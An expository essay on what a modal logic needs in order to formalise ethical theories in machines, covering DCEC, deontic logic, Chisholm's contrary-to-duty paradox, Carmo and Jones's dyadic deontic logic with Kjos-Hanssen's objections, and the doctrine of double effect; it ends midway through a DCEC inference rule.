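# What a modal logic must provide to model an ethical theory in a machine

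## The problem and the list of requirements

Modeling an ethical theory in a machine means writing the theory as sentences of a formal logic, so that a program can work out what the theory requires in a particular case. The theory's general claims become axioms, and the facts of the case become further sentences. A verdict is whatever the program can prove from the two together. Suppose a theory has a single axiom: for any agent x and any act y, if x has promised to do y, then it is obligatory that x does y. Suppose also that a delivery robot has promised to bring a medicine by noon. The program can substitute the robot for x and the delivery for y, apply the conditional, and prove that the robot is obligated to bring the medicine by noon. If no proof exists, the theory as written does not settle the case, and its author has to decide whether the act is therefore permitted.

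A machine model of an ethical theory has two uses. An artificial agent might reason with it and act on the results, or an outside program might use it to check a system that was built another way. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) considered both uses in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, and thought the second could work even for a neural network, as long as the network exposes its intentions and the prohibitions it works under. Much of the appeal in either case is that the logic produces a proof another person can read and check. But the logic must be able to express everything the theory relies on, and ordinary logics cannot express some of it.

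*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019), from a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gives the most explicit account of what is still needed. It lists four requirements for the logic and three for the program that reasons with it. The paper distinguishes an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, from an ethical principle, which is a single declarative statement under a theory, such as that one ought always to act with the intention of maximising everyone's utility. The requirements cover both theories and principles, and understanding them takes some background in logic.

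### Modal operators and what they mean

First-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, has names, predicates such as "is tall", connectives such as "not" and "if", and the quantifiers "for all" and "for some". It has no equivalent of "it is obligatory that", which the promise axiom already requires. That phrase is a modal operator, a symbol placed before a sentence to show how the sentence holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* entry gives the usual symbols. The deontic operators O, P and F stand for "it is obligatory that", "it is permitted that" and "it is forbidden that". K and B, each with an agent's name attached, stand for "knows that" and "believes that"; K is an epistemic operator. Other modal operators express time.

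"Not" also goes in front of a sentence, but a truth table can define it because "not A" is true exactly when A is false. No such table exists for the modal operators. "Dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true. Similarly, knowing that the robot brings the medicine doesn't tell us whether it ought to. Logicians have two main ways to define the modal operators without a truth table.

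The more common way uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, and an accessibility relation, which determines which worlds count from the standpoint of each world. An agent knows a sentence at a world if the sentence is true at every world the agent cannot tell apart from that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example with two worlds. Zoe can hear a yard but cannot see it. The hen there never stops clucking, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. In world 1 the yard holds a hen and a dog; in world 2, the actual one, it holds only the hen. Zoe cannot tell these worlds apart. She knows there is a hen because both worlds have one, but she does not know that there is no dog, although this is true, because world 1 has one.

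For obligation, the accessible worlds are the ones where everything is as it ought to be. Suppose the robot brings the medicine in world 1 and fails to in world 2, and that only world 1 is ideal. At world 2 it is then true that the robot ought to bring the medicine and false that it does. O and K therefore need different axioms. Whatever an agent knows is true, so for knowledge each world must be accessible from itself. Obligation cannot have that condition, because agents can fail to do what they ought to do. Most deontic logicians require instead that every world have at least one ideal world accessible from it, which yields an axiom called D, that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. This axiom rules out real conflicts of duty, which some philosophers think are possible.

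The alternative is proof-theoretic semantics, whose central notion is "that of proof rather than truth", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*. It goes back to a remark by the logician Gerhard Gentzen in the 1930s. In Gentzen's system, each connective has introduction rules for inferring a sentence containing it and elimination rules for drawing inferences from such a sentence. Gentzen suggested that the introduction rules work as definitions. On this view, to know what "if A then B" means is to know that one may assert it after deriving B from the assumption A.

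The Rensselaer group extends the idea from connectives to mental and moral verbs. Its logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), is one of a family described on the RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* page. To build such a logic, one starts with a logical system that has a language, inference rules and a semantics, adds operators for verbs such as knowing, deciding and communicating, deletes the semantics, and writes inference rules for the new operators. In DCEC, one rule for the knowledge operator K lets the reasoner infer A from "a knows at time t that A". Under another, if an agent knows certain premises at one time and A is provable from them, the agent knows A at that time and at every later time.

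That second rule produces agents who never forget and never miss a consequence of what they know. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord grant that people are not like this and call their agents idealised. Agents modelled with possible worlds would also know every consequence of what they know, since whatever follows from sentences true at all the accessible worlds is true at all of them too. The approaches differ mainly in how easily they can be extended and how their rules can be shown to be safe. A calculus defined by rules is easy to extend, because a new operator needs only new rules, but bad rules can make everything provable from anything. The standard example is an invented connective, "tonk", which has the introduction rule of "or" and the elimination rule of "and". From A one may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" one may infer B. A logician who uses possible worlds can rule out this problem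 by exhibiting one model in which all the axioms are true, while someone who has deleted the models needs another argument that the rules are safe.

Under either approach, operators can be nested. For example, DCEC has a rule that if one agent tells another that A, the hearer believes that the speaker believes A. Such nested attitudes, or attitudes about attitudes, seem to make up much of moral life. To lie to someone is roughly to try to make them believe something one does not believe. A rescuer may act because she believes that a bystander believes she ought to help. Her belief has the form B(a, t, B(b, t, O(…))), where a is the rescuer, b is the bystander and t is the time.

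### Why knowledge cannot be an ordinary predicate

It would be convenient to do without modal operators and treat "knows" as a predicate that relates an agent to a claim, much as "owns" relates a person to a knife. Programs that search for first-order proofs are fast and have decades of work behind them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show in five lines what goes wrong. An agent a has worked out that the killer is whoever owns a certain knife. The agent does not know that Moe is the killer. Moe, as it happens, owns the knife. Nothing in this story is contradictory, and detective fiction depends on it. Write m for Moe, o for the owner of the knife, and C(x) for "x is the killer". If K is a first-order predicate, the following is a correct proof:

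1. K(a, C(o)) (Given)
2. ¬K(a, C(m)) (Given)
3. m = o (Given)
4. K(a, C(m)) (1 and 3)
5. Contradiction (2 and 4)

The faulty step is the one to line 4. It uses a rule that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* entry calls Identity Elimination. If two terms refer to the same thing, the rule lets us replace one with the other in any sentence we already have. For example, if the owner of the knife is tall, then Moe is tall. But the rule fails after "knows that". An intensional context (with an s; the word has nothing directly to do with intending) is a place in a sentence where swapping two names for the same thing can change the truth value. First-order logic has no such contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* entry explains that this was by design, because the logic was developed mainly to capture reasoning in mathematics, where the swap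 is always safe. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a machine holding those three true premises could prove both that it ought to report Moe to the police and that it ought not to.

A modal operator removes the contradiction. The agent's evidence might leave two worlds open: the actual one, where Moe owns the knife and is the killer, and another, where Larry owns it and is the killer. The agent knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, because this is true in both worlds, but does not know that Moe is the killer, because this is true only in the actual one. All three premises can therefore be true together. DCEC gets the same result by forbidding substitution inside K. If the agent later learns that Moe owns the knife, it can correctly infer that Moe is the killer.

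The possible-worlds repair works here because "the owner of the knife" picks out different people in different worlds. But on the philosopher Saul Kripke's widely held view, a proper name refers to the same individual in every world. If so, the repair does not help with the case of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly and apparently does not believe that Clark Kent can, because "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" are true at exactly the same worlds. Philosophers still disagree about such cases, and some deny that the substitution fails. A designer does not have to wait for them to agree. It seems safer to build a reasoner that substitutes one term for another only when the agent itself believes the identity, and a calculus made of rules can impose that condition directly.

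The knife example rules out the quick approach of treating "knows" as one more predicate, but first-order logic can still be used. One can encode the entire proof system of a modal logic in first-order logic and reason there, which Govindarajulu and colleagues describe as accurate but potentially inefficient. Their own prover instead replaces modal sentences with plain symbols before it calls a first-order program.

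### Acts and their effects

Many ethical theories judge an act at least partly by its effects, so the machine also needs a way to compute them. DCEC takes this from the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It is a set of first-order axioms about which facts events start and stop, and which facts hold at each time. A fact that can change over time, such as "the gun is loaded", is called a fluent. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained* describes the method as inferring what is true at each time from what happens at each time and what actions do. Under the main axiom, a fluent holds at a time if an earlier event started it and no event in between stopped it.

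One of Shanahan's examples is an old test problem in which someone loads a gun at time 1, sneezes at time 2 and shoots at time 3. Loading starts the fluent "loaded", and shooting starts the fluent "dead" if "loaded" holds at that moment. These facts do not yet imply that the victim is dead at time 4, because they do not rule out that sneezing unloads the gun. Writing down every non-effect of every action would be hopeless, and the frame problem is the difficulty of avoiding this. Shanahan solves it by assuming by default that the only events are those listed and that their only effects are those stated, which is enough to derive that the victim is dead at time 4.

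But the predicted death follows only by default. If we add an event that unloads the gun at time 2, the death no longer follows, whereas in ordinary logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Any moral verdict that rests on the predicted death can be withdrawn in the same way.

The event calculus contains no modal operators. Shanahan mentions that one could build a modal logic for actions from scratch, but uses predicates instead. Predicates are adequate for physical facts, because "the gun is loaded at time 2" stays true whatever name is used for the gun. But a statement of what somebody believes about the gun can become false when the name changes. DCEC therefore keeps the event calculus as its first-order core and adds modal operators.

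### An early proposal: DEAL

The idea that moral reasoning needs several families of operators at once predates DCEC's use in ethics. In *Deontic Logic and Computer-Supported Computer Ethics*, van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) noticed that moral claims in disputes over intellectual property, privacy, access to information and responsibility for information had a common form, in which someone ought to, is permitted to, or is forbidden to do something that affects what somebody knows. Expressing such a claim requires a deontic operator, an epistemic operator and an action operator, a combination they called DEAL (deontic, epistemic and action logic).

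To represent action, they borrowed the operator "stit", read "sees to it that", from the philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. The claim that agent a has a responsibility to inform everyone of A becomes O(a stit ∀x Kₓ A), which reads "it ought to be that a sees to it that everyone knows A". They also formalized the Latin saying that what is permitted to Jove is not permitted to an ox, as the claim that not everything one agent may do is permitted to every agent.

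DEAL remained a sketch, because the paper gives axioms for each of the three logics but none that connect them. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst acknowledged that mixed formulas had received little study, that the book by Belnap and colleagues did not consider the three-way combination, and that interesting interactions might turn up. They hoped that theorem provers for modal logic would make the scheme usable, but described the existing ones as hard to use and limited to one or two varieties of Unix.

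*Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) presents a logic of the same type. It combines obligation, seeing to it, knowledge and necessity in one language, with a single possible-worlds semantics and a complete set of axioms. Its obligations have a direction, so that agent a owes something to agent b in particular. Completeness is easy to achieve here because the logic includes no assumptions about how the operators interact. The logic also has no times and no quantifiers. Without quantifiers, which DEAL's sample formulas already had, a right that a person holds against everybody has to be written as a long conjunction, with one clause for each other agent.

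### The 2019 list

Govindarajulu and colleagues arrived at their requirements by taking one principle and asking what a logic needs in order to state it. The principle is the doctrine of double effect, on which an act that does both good and harm can be permissible if, roughly, the good is large enough and the agent neither intends the harm nor uses it as a means. They used an extended version that also allows for self-sacrifice. The core requirements for the logic are these:

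- R1, multiple modalities. Ethical principles refer to an agent's beliefs, intentions, obligations and so on, so the logic must handle all of these kinds of operator.
- R2, time-indexed modalities. What counts is what the agent believes and intends at the time of the act, so each operator must carry a time.
- R3, de se agent modalities. The logic must express an agent's beliefs about itself as itself.
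- R4, quantifiers. Comparing actions, and ranking them by their consequences, takes "for all" and "for some".

R3 is the least familiar requirement. Suppose a robot watches a security monitor and sees a robot standing under a falling beam. It believes that the robot on the screen is in danger. It is that robot but has not realised this, so it does not step aside. It lacks a de se belief, one it would express with "I". As in the knife example, there are two ways of picking out one individual and the belief goes with only one of them, but here the individual is the agent itself. The extended doctrine depends on the difference between a de se belief and a belief about "the robot on the screen" because it relaxes the ban on using harm as a means when the agent knows that the harm will fall on itself alone.

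R4 has a drawback that the other three requirements do not obviously share. If a logic contains full first-order quantification, no program can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and are somewhat reassured that software verification has the same limit.

The reasoner, the program that uses the logic, should have built-in theories of simple arithmetic and causation so that it can compute the consequences and causes of actions efficiently. It should be able to explain its reasoning in a form that people can understand and verify. It should also be able to find the most ethical action in a situation, as well as prove that a proposed action is ethical.

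The list has no separate requirement for event reasoning or nested attitudes, although the Rensselaer group's own logic relies heavily on both. Event reasoning enters only through the reasoner's built-in theory of causation, as if it were a matter of efficient computing, but a theory that judges acts by their effects can hardly be stated without some account of effects. Nested attitudes enter through R3's sample sentence, in which agent a believes that she herself believes something. Read strictly, R1 requires only several kinds of operator, so a logic could satisfy it without being able to put one agent's belief inside another's.

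Govindarajulu and colleagues also name two features that some ethical theories may need: the representation of uncertainty, and counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. They leave both off the core list because there had been less discussion of them, but that does not show that ethics can manage without them. Omitting counterfactuals also fits poorly with the principle behind the list, because the extended doctrine that the list draws on needs them. One condition of that doctrine is that the agent would rather the situation were different and the act unnecessary. Two years earlier, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had described the same condition as counterfactual and set it aside as too hard to formalise for the time being.

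The two features were also feasible. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) models counterfactuals in DCEC itself, and *Strength Factors* (2017) presents an uncertainty system for a quantified modal logic, though it reports that very little earlier work of that kind existed.

The paper says its requirements are also necessary for other theories and principles, such as virtue ethics and akrasia, which is giving in to temptation against one's own moral principles. But it supports each requirement with only a sentence or two of motivation, drawn mostly from double effect, and the same group had formalised the other two examples in the same calculus. Theories that other people have formalised in other logics are therefore a fairer test. The list would be too long if someone properly captured an ethical theory in a logic without, say, times or de se beliefs, and too short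 if a theory broke down in a logic that met all four requirements.

DCEC's treatment of obligation already suggests the second kind of failure. Its operator O has two places, one for a condition and one for what is obligatory under it, because the ordinary one-place "ought" is known to lead to contradictions. None of the requirements R1 to R4 requires an obligation operator to have this second place.

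## Chisholm's four sentences and broken duties

The one-place "ought" runs into problems when the logic has to work out what someone should do after breaking a duty. Moral and legal codes contain many obligations that come into force when someone breaks another obligation, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations. If you hurt a friend you should apologise, and if you return a library book late you must pay a fine. Machines need them too. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give the example of a smart home that handles personal data around the clock. It should be able to check whether it is complying with European data protection law, and act accordingly if it is not.

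The trouble shows up in standard deontic logic, also known as KD, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes as the most cited and studied system in the field. KD adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic, along with two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, then so is its "then" part.
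- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then so is Op.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, which is strange, but most logicians tolerate it as a convenience. Together with K, it also implies that if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need his help. The man ought to go and help them. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. And he does not go. These four sentences are plainly consistent, and most people could name someone they fit. But write g for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", and KD gives the following proof:

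1. Og, given
2. O(g → t), given
3. ¬g → O¬t, given
4. ¬g, given
5. Og → Ot, from 2 by K
6. Ot, from 1 and 5
7. O¬t, from 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬t, from 6 by D
9. Contradiction, from 7 and 8

Lines 6 and 7 come from two kinds of detachment, which means inferring an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. Line 6 follows from another obligation, since he ought to go and so ought to do what goes with going. Line 7 follows from a fact, since he is not going and so ought to do what goes with staying at home. Both inferences look right, but line 6 concerns what would happen if everything went as it should, while line 7 concerns what he should do as things are, and KD has a single O for both. Its possible-worlds semantics has the same limitation, because it separates the ideal worlds from the others but cannot rank the others. Chisholm's third sentence needs such a ranking because it compares two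 ways of staying at home, neither of which is ideal.

The second and third sentences look alike in English, but O stands outside the conditional in one and inside it in the other, so the translation might seem to be at fault. Translating both the same way does remove the contradiction, but it makes one of Chisholm's sentences redundant. If we write the second as g → Ot, to match the third, it follows from ¬g alone, because in propositional logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. It would equally follow that if he goes, he ought to burn down their barn. If we instead write the third as O(¬g → ¬t), to match the second, it follows from Og, because ¬g → ¬t follows logically from g.

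Giving up axiom D, as believers in real conflicts of duty do, does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that Ot and O¬t would both still be provable, although Chisholm's story contains no dilemma. In K, the logic that remains without D, those two formulas also imply Or for any r, so a man who fails to help his neighbours would be obligated to do everything and to refrain from everything.

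### What an adequate formalisation must do

José Carmo and Andrew Jones drew up a list of requirements for any solution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as nine items. Two are the ones that KD fails: the translated sentences must be consistent, and none of them may follow from the others. Two more concern the translation itself. The second and third sentences should have the same logical structure, since both say what ought to happen on a condition. And the form given to each sentence should not depend on which other sentences are present. This last requirement matters a good deal for a machine. "If he does not go, he ought not to tell them" is a contrary-to-duty obligation only because he ought to go, and a program that receives its norms one at a time may not have received that one yet.

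Another three items are that the logic should let us derive the man's ideal obligation, which is to go and to tell them, derive his actual obligation given that he is staying at home, which is not to tell them, and express that he has violated an obligation. A formalisation that deleted "he ought to go" once he failed to go would be consistent, but it would not record that he had done anything wrong.

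The logic must also avoid the pragmatic oddity. Writing the second sentence as g → Ot in KD removes the contradiction, but Og and O¬t are both still provable. Together they imply O(g ∧ ¬t), which means that the man ought to turn up unannounced, a duty that none of the four sentences states. The encyclopedia gives a starker example. You promise to help a friend on Friday but break the promise, so you ought to apologise on Saturday. In KD it follows that you ought to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

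Finally, the solution must work for cases that involve no action or passage of time. Suppose there ought to be no dog at a house, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. We cannot avoid the difficulty here by saying that one obligation expired before the other began.

### Carmo and Jones's logic

Carmo and Jones's answer is a dyadic deontic logic (DDL). Its basic operator has two places, so O(t/g) reads "given that he goes, he ought to tell them". Researchers have since used DDL to formalise Gewirth's argument for rights and Kant's universal law. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) defines DDL compactly and proves that one can translate it without loss into higher-order logic, for which good theorem provers already exist.

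A DDL model assigns two sets of worlds to each world s. The actual versions of s, written av(s), are the worlds still open given what the agents have decided to do. The potential versions, pv(s), are those that would be open if the agents had decided differently, and they include everything in av(s). The function ob takes any set of worlds as a context and returns the propositions that are obligatory in it. A proposition here is the set of worlds where it is true. O(t/g) holds if t is among the propositions that ob returns for the context g.

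The two kinds of unconditional obligation, actual and ideal, come from applying ob to av(s) and pv(s) respectively. A proposition is actually obligatory at s if it is obligatory in the context av(s) and false in some world in av(s). Ideal obligation is defined the same way, with pv(s) in place of av(s).

Suppose the man has firmly decided to stay at home but has not yet decided whether to tell the neighbours he is coming. Four outcomes are potentially possible: he goes and tells them, he goes unannounced, he stays at home and says nothing, or he stays at home after telling them he is coming. Only the last two are actually possible. Since he ought not to tell them given that he does not go, he has an actual obligation not to tell them. In the wider context he ought to go, and given that he goes he ought to tell them, so he has an ideal obligation to do both. The logic can express that he violates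 this ideal obligation. He no longer has an actual obligation to go, because he goes in none of the worlds still open to him and nothing impossible is obligatory. The obligation to go is ideal and the obligation not to tell them is actual, so the logic does not combine them into an obligation to go unannounced.

For this result, it must be settled, not merely true, that he will not go, and he must still be able either to tell them or not to tell them. This raises the question of which obligations are supposed to guide action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both kinds cannot, because no possible world satisfies both, and that if neither does, the solution loses much of its value. If only actual obligations guide action, people can escape being told to do their duty by firmly deciding not to do it. The encyclopedia also objects that "ought" does not seem to have two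 meanings here, and suggests that the two obligations are of one kind but in force at different times.

Even so, the encyclopedia concludes that DDL satisfies all nine requirements. Whether it really does depends on the conditions that Carmo and Jones place on ob, which they label as follows:

- 5(a): Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- 5(b): Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters.
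- 5(c): If two propositions are obligatory in a context, so is their conjunction. (A later, weaker version requires that both can be true together in that context.)
- 5(d): If something is obligatory in a narrow context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either the narrow context does not obtain or the thing is done.
- 5(e): If something is obligatory in a wide context, it remains obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.

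Each condition sounds reasonable on its own.

### Kjos-Hanssen's results

The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen first objected to the logic in *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016), a term paper he wrote as a student in Oslo, with Jones as his adviser, twenty years before its release. Carmo and Jones dealt with his argument by weakening 5(c). In *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations*, Gabbay and Schlechta (2010) reported discrepancies and incompleteness and proposed a modified system. Kjos-Hanssen (2017) found a stronger argument that does not use 5(c), which he presented in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*.

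For example, let b be "he burns down the neighbours' barn", and suppose he could either burn it down or leave it standing, whether or not he goes to help.

1. He ought to go. (Given)
2. Given that he goes or does not burn the barn, he ought to go. (5(e))
3. He ought to go or burn the barn. (5(d))
4. Given that he does not go, he ought to go or burn the barn. (5(e))
5. Given that he does not go, he ought to burn the barn. (5(b))

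The problem is the move from 3 to 4. "He ought to go or burn the barn" is harmless as long as it is only a weak consequence of "he ought to go", because he can satisfy it by going. Condition 5(e) carries it over to a context where he cannot go, so he can satisfy it only by burning the barn. Kjos-Hanssen calls the conclusion "patently absurd", which seems right.

The theorem also undoes the treatment of Chisholm's own example. Substituting t for b gives the result that if the man does not go, he ought to tell the neighbours he is coming. Substituting ¬t gives the result that in that case he ought not to tell them. Chisholm's third sentence is therefore redundant once we grant that staying at home in silence is possible, so the requirement of independence fails. The man also has two conflicting actual obligations. The weakened 5(c) keeps this from being a formal contradiction, since obligations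 that cannot be fulfilled together no longer combine, but the story contains no such dilemma.

Kjos-Hanssen's proposed repair starts from a function F that picks out the ideal worlds in each context. In his view, 5(d) and 5(e) belong to different notions of obligation. A proposition is weakly obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds of the context, and perhaps in others, and strongly obligatory if, within the context, it is true in exactly the ideal worlds. Condition 5(d) suits weak obligation, as long as standards can relax but not tighten when the context narrows. Condition 5(e) suits strong obligation. For weak obligation, he replaces 5(e) with the principle that standards relax only when necessary, so if some of the ideal worlds remain in the narrower context, those are the ideal worlds there.

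Weak obligation seems the better choice for Chisholm's case. If strong obligation satisfies 5(e), "he ought to go" and "given that he goes, he ought to tell them" can both be true only if going unannounced is impossible. With weak obligation, we can let F pick going and telling them as ideal overall, and not telling them as ideal given that he stays at home. All of Chisholm's conditional obligations are then true, and the one about the barn is false. The sets av and pv can stay unchanged, although Kjos-Hanssen left reworking the rest of DDL to future research.

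Such a function also induces a ranking of worlds from better to worse. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot had argued that contrary-to-duty reasoning needs a preference ordering, while Carmo and Jones thought it depended mainly on what is settled. The repaired version uses both, because the context represents what is settled and F picks out the best of the remaining worlds.

Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) showed that the revised system has a milder form of the same problem. His argument uses a further condition, 5(f), which says that anything obligatory in each of two contexts is also obligatory in their union. The example is a student called James, who is sitting an exam with possible grades A, B, C, D and F.

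1. Given that his grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C. (Both assumed)
2. In each of these contexts, it ought to be A or C. (5(b))
3. Given that his grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. (5(f))
4. Given that it is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. (5(e))
5. Given that it is B, C or D, it ought to be C. (5(b))

So if James cannot get an A, he ought to get a C, even though a B is available. This fault is less alarming than an obligation to commit arson, but it might be more dangerous in a machine because the output looks sensible. A robot that could not bring the best medicine would be obligated to bring a barely adequate one, even if a good one were available. Weak obligation avoids this too, since B is now the ideal grade in the last context.

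The same paper contains a result about the strongest system that Carmo and Jones suggested in 1997, with 5(e) and the original 5(c). Apart from models with no obligations, or none that anyone could violate, every finite model of that system has exactly one forbidden world, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. Such a model cannot make it true that the man ought to go if there are two different ways for him to stay at home. Kjos-Hanssen checked the paper's mathematical claims in the proof assistant Lean. The results apply to different versions of DDL:

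| Result | Conditions used | Versions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Any unrelated act that is still possible becomes obligatory after a breach (2017) | 5(b), 5(d), 5(e) | The 1997 and 2002 versions that include 5(e); the 2013 system; the 2018 translation into higher-order logic |
| A merely acceptable outcome becomes obligatory (2026) | 5(b), 5(e), 5(f) | The 2022 system, and the earlier ones with 5(e), because 5(f) follows from their other conditions |
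| At most one forbidden world (2026) | 5(a) to 5(e), with the original 5(c) | The strongest 1997 version only |

### The dispute over DCEC

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that DCEC's two-place obligation operator blocks the contradictions on the Stanford encyclopedia's standard list "and beyond", but they give no proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, disagree. They count the double-effect paper among several works that have some combination of four weaknesses, one of which is trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, and they warn that accepting such trouble is potentially dangerous. However, they do not derive a contradiction or any other unwanted result in DCEC. Their paper, published two years after the theorem about the barn, also describes their own extension of DDL as immune to contrary-to-duty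 paradoxes.

The published rules allow a partial check. Govindarajulu and colleagues set out a small fragment of DCEC with operators for belief, obligation and goals. It has just one rule for obligation: if an agent believes that φ, and believes that it is obligated to ψ if φ, then ψ becomes one of its goals. Let the agent be Chisholm's man, and suppose he believes the following:

- The neighbours need help.
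- If they need help, he is obligated to go.
- If he goes, he is obligated to tell them.
- If he does not go, he is obligated not to tell them.
- He does not go.

No contradiction follows, because the fragment has no counterpart of K or D. We therefore cannot derive one obligation from another or repeat the steps that produced Ot and ¬O¬t in KD. The sentences are also independent of one another, and the conditional obligations all have the same form. On this evidence, the Rensselaer group's claim holds for Chisholm's contradiction.

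But the rule applies twice. The man believes that the neighbours need help, so going becomes a goal. He also believes that he is not going, so not telling them becomes a goal. He aims both to go and not to tell them, so the pragmatic oddity reappears in his goals. In the promise example, he would aim both to keep his promise and to apologise for breaking it. The full DCEC has a corresponding rule that produces intentions instead of goals and also requires that the agent actually has the obligation. Under that rule, he would intend to go while believing that he will not.

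Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore seem to be right that a problem remains, though it is not a contradiction. DCEC avoids the contradiction largely because it has very little logic of obligation. It has no rule for deriving the man's ideal obligation to go and tell them, and no way to mark the obligation to go as one that can no longer guide him. Its grammar also allows only doing or not doing an action in the second place of O, so "there ought to be no dog" has no direct translation. (The trolley example in the same paper puts a statement about deaths there, so the restriction may not be strict.) One could patch Chisholm's case by making the obligation to go conditional on the man's not having decided against it. But then the form of that sentence would depend on the others, and his failure to go would no longer count as a violation.

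### What the 2019 list leaves out

None of the 2019 requirements covers this. The fragment just tested meets R1, R2 and R4, according to its authors, and adding de se beliefs (R3) would change nothing, since the man knows who he is. The time indices of R2 help when the breach is over before the new duty falls due, as with Friday's promise and Saturday's apology. They don't help in Chisholm's story, where telling the neighbours would come before going, or with the dog and the sign, which are there at the same time.

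DCEC and DDL both have a two-place operator and still have problems, while some recent proposals do without one, so this operator is not the missing requirement either. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) lets a reasoner derive an obligation only if it is consistent with the known facts. If a manager has not reviewed a budget, she ought not to submit it, but the duty to review it holds only when we set the facts aside. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) treats norms as constraints that other norms can pre-empt, not as premises for drawing conclusions.

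This case therefore adds the requirement that the logic let one derive what an agent ought to do now from a set of norms and the fact that the agent has broken or will break one of them. The derivation must not introduce conflicts or unrelated duties that the norms do not contain, and must not combine the broken duty with the one that replaces it. The broken duty must still count as broken. Double effect, the principle behind the 2019 list, is a test of whether a proposed act is permissible. It has no clause about what an agent owes after doing something impermissible, which may be why the list doesn't include this requirement.

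## The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may use force in self-defence even if the attacker dies, as long as he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* entry, later versions all distinguish harm caused as a side effect of pursuing a good end from harm caused as a means to it. In a stock example, a tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians will die, while a terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The doctrine can permit the tactical bombing but not the terror bombing, even if the same number of people die.

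Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count an act as complying with the doctrine if it meets these conditions:

- C1: The act is not forbidden.
- C2: The net goodness of the act is greater than some positive threshold γ.
- C3a: What the agent intends is the good effects and nothing else.
- C3b: It has no intention of causing any bad effect.
- C4: The good effects do not come about by means of the bad ones.
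- C5: If there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different and it did not have to act.

C1 to C4 are close to the traditional Catholic conditions, while C5 had not appeared in earlier formal treatments. Each condition creates its own demands:

| Condition | What it takes to state or check it | Place in the 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | An obligation operator | R1 |
| C2 | Predicting effects and adding up their values | Built-in arithmetic and causation |
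| C3a, C3b | An intention operator with a time; "for some" and "for all" over effects | R1, R2, R4 |
| C4 | A relation of means between one effect and another | Causation, in part |
| C5 | Desires and beliefs about how things might have been | R1; counterfactuals are off the core list |

R3 does not appear because it comes from an exception for self-sacrifice that the 2017 version lacks. In the 2019 version, Govindarajulu and colleagues also reworded C1 and C2 to require that the agent believe, when acting, that the act is not forbidden and does enough good. A rescuer with a faulty map could therefore satisfy the reworded C2 with an act that helps nobody.

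### How DCEC expresses intentions and obligations

DCEC is a sorted logic, so every term has a type and every symbol accepts only certain types. The main sorts are agents, moments, events, fluents and action types. An action type is an abstract action, such as pushing. Combining it with an agent gives a particular action, which is a kind of event. The formula happens(action(a, α), t) means that agent a does α at moment t, and holds(f, t) means that fluent f is true at t.

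The operators K, B, D and I, for knowledge, belief, desire and intention, each take an agent, a time and a formula. The obligation operator O takes four arguments, and O(a, t, φ, χ) means "at time t, a is obligated to χ if φ", where χ is usually doing or not doing some action. DCEC has no separate symbol for "forbidden", so a prohibition is written as an obligation not to perform the action.

One rule derives intentions from obligations. It has three premises:

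1. B(a, t, φ): the agent believes that the condition φ holds.
2. B(a, t, O(a, t, φ, χ)): the agent believes that it is obligated to χ if φ.
3. O(a, t, φ, χ): the agent really has this obligation.

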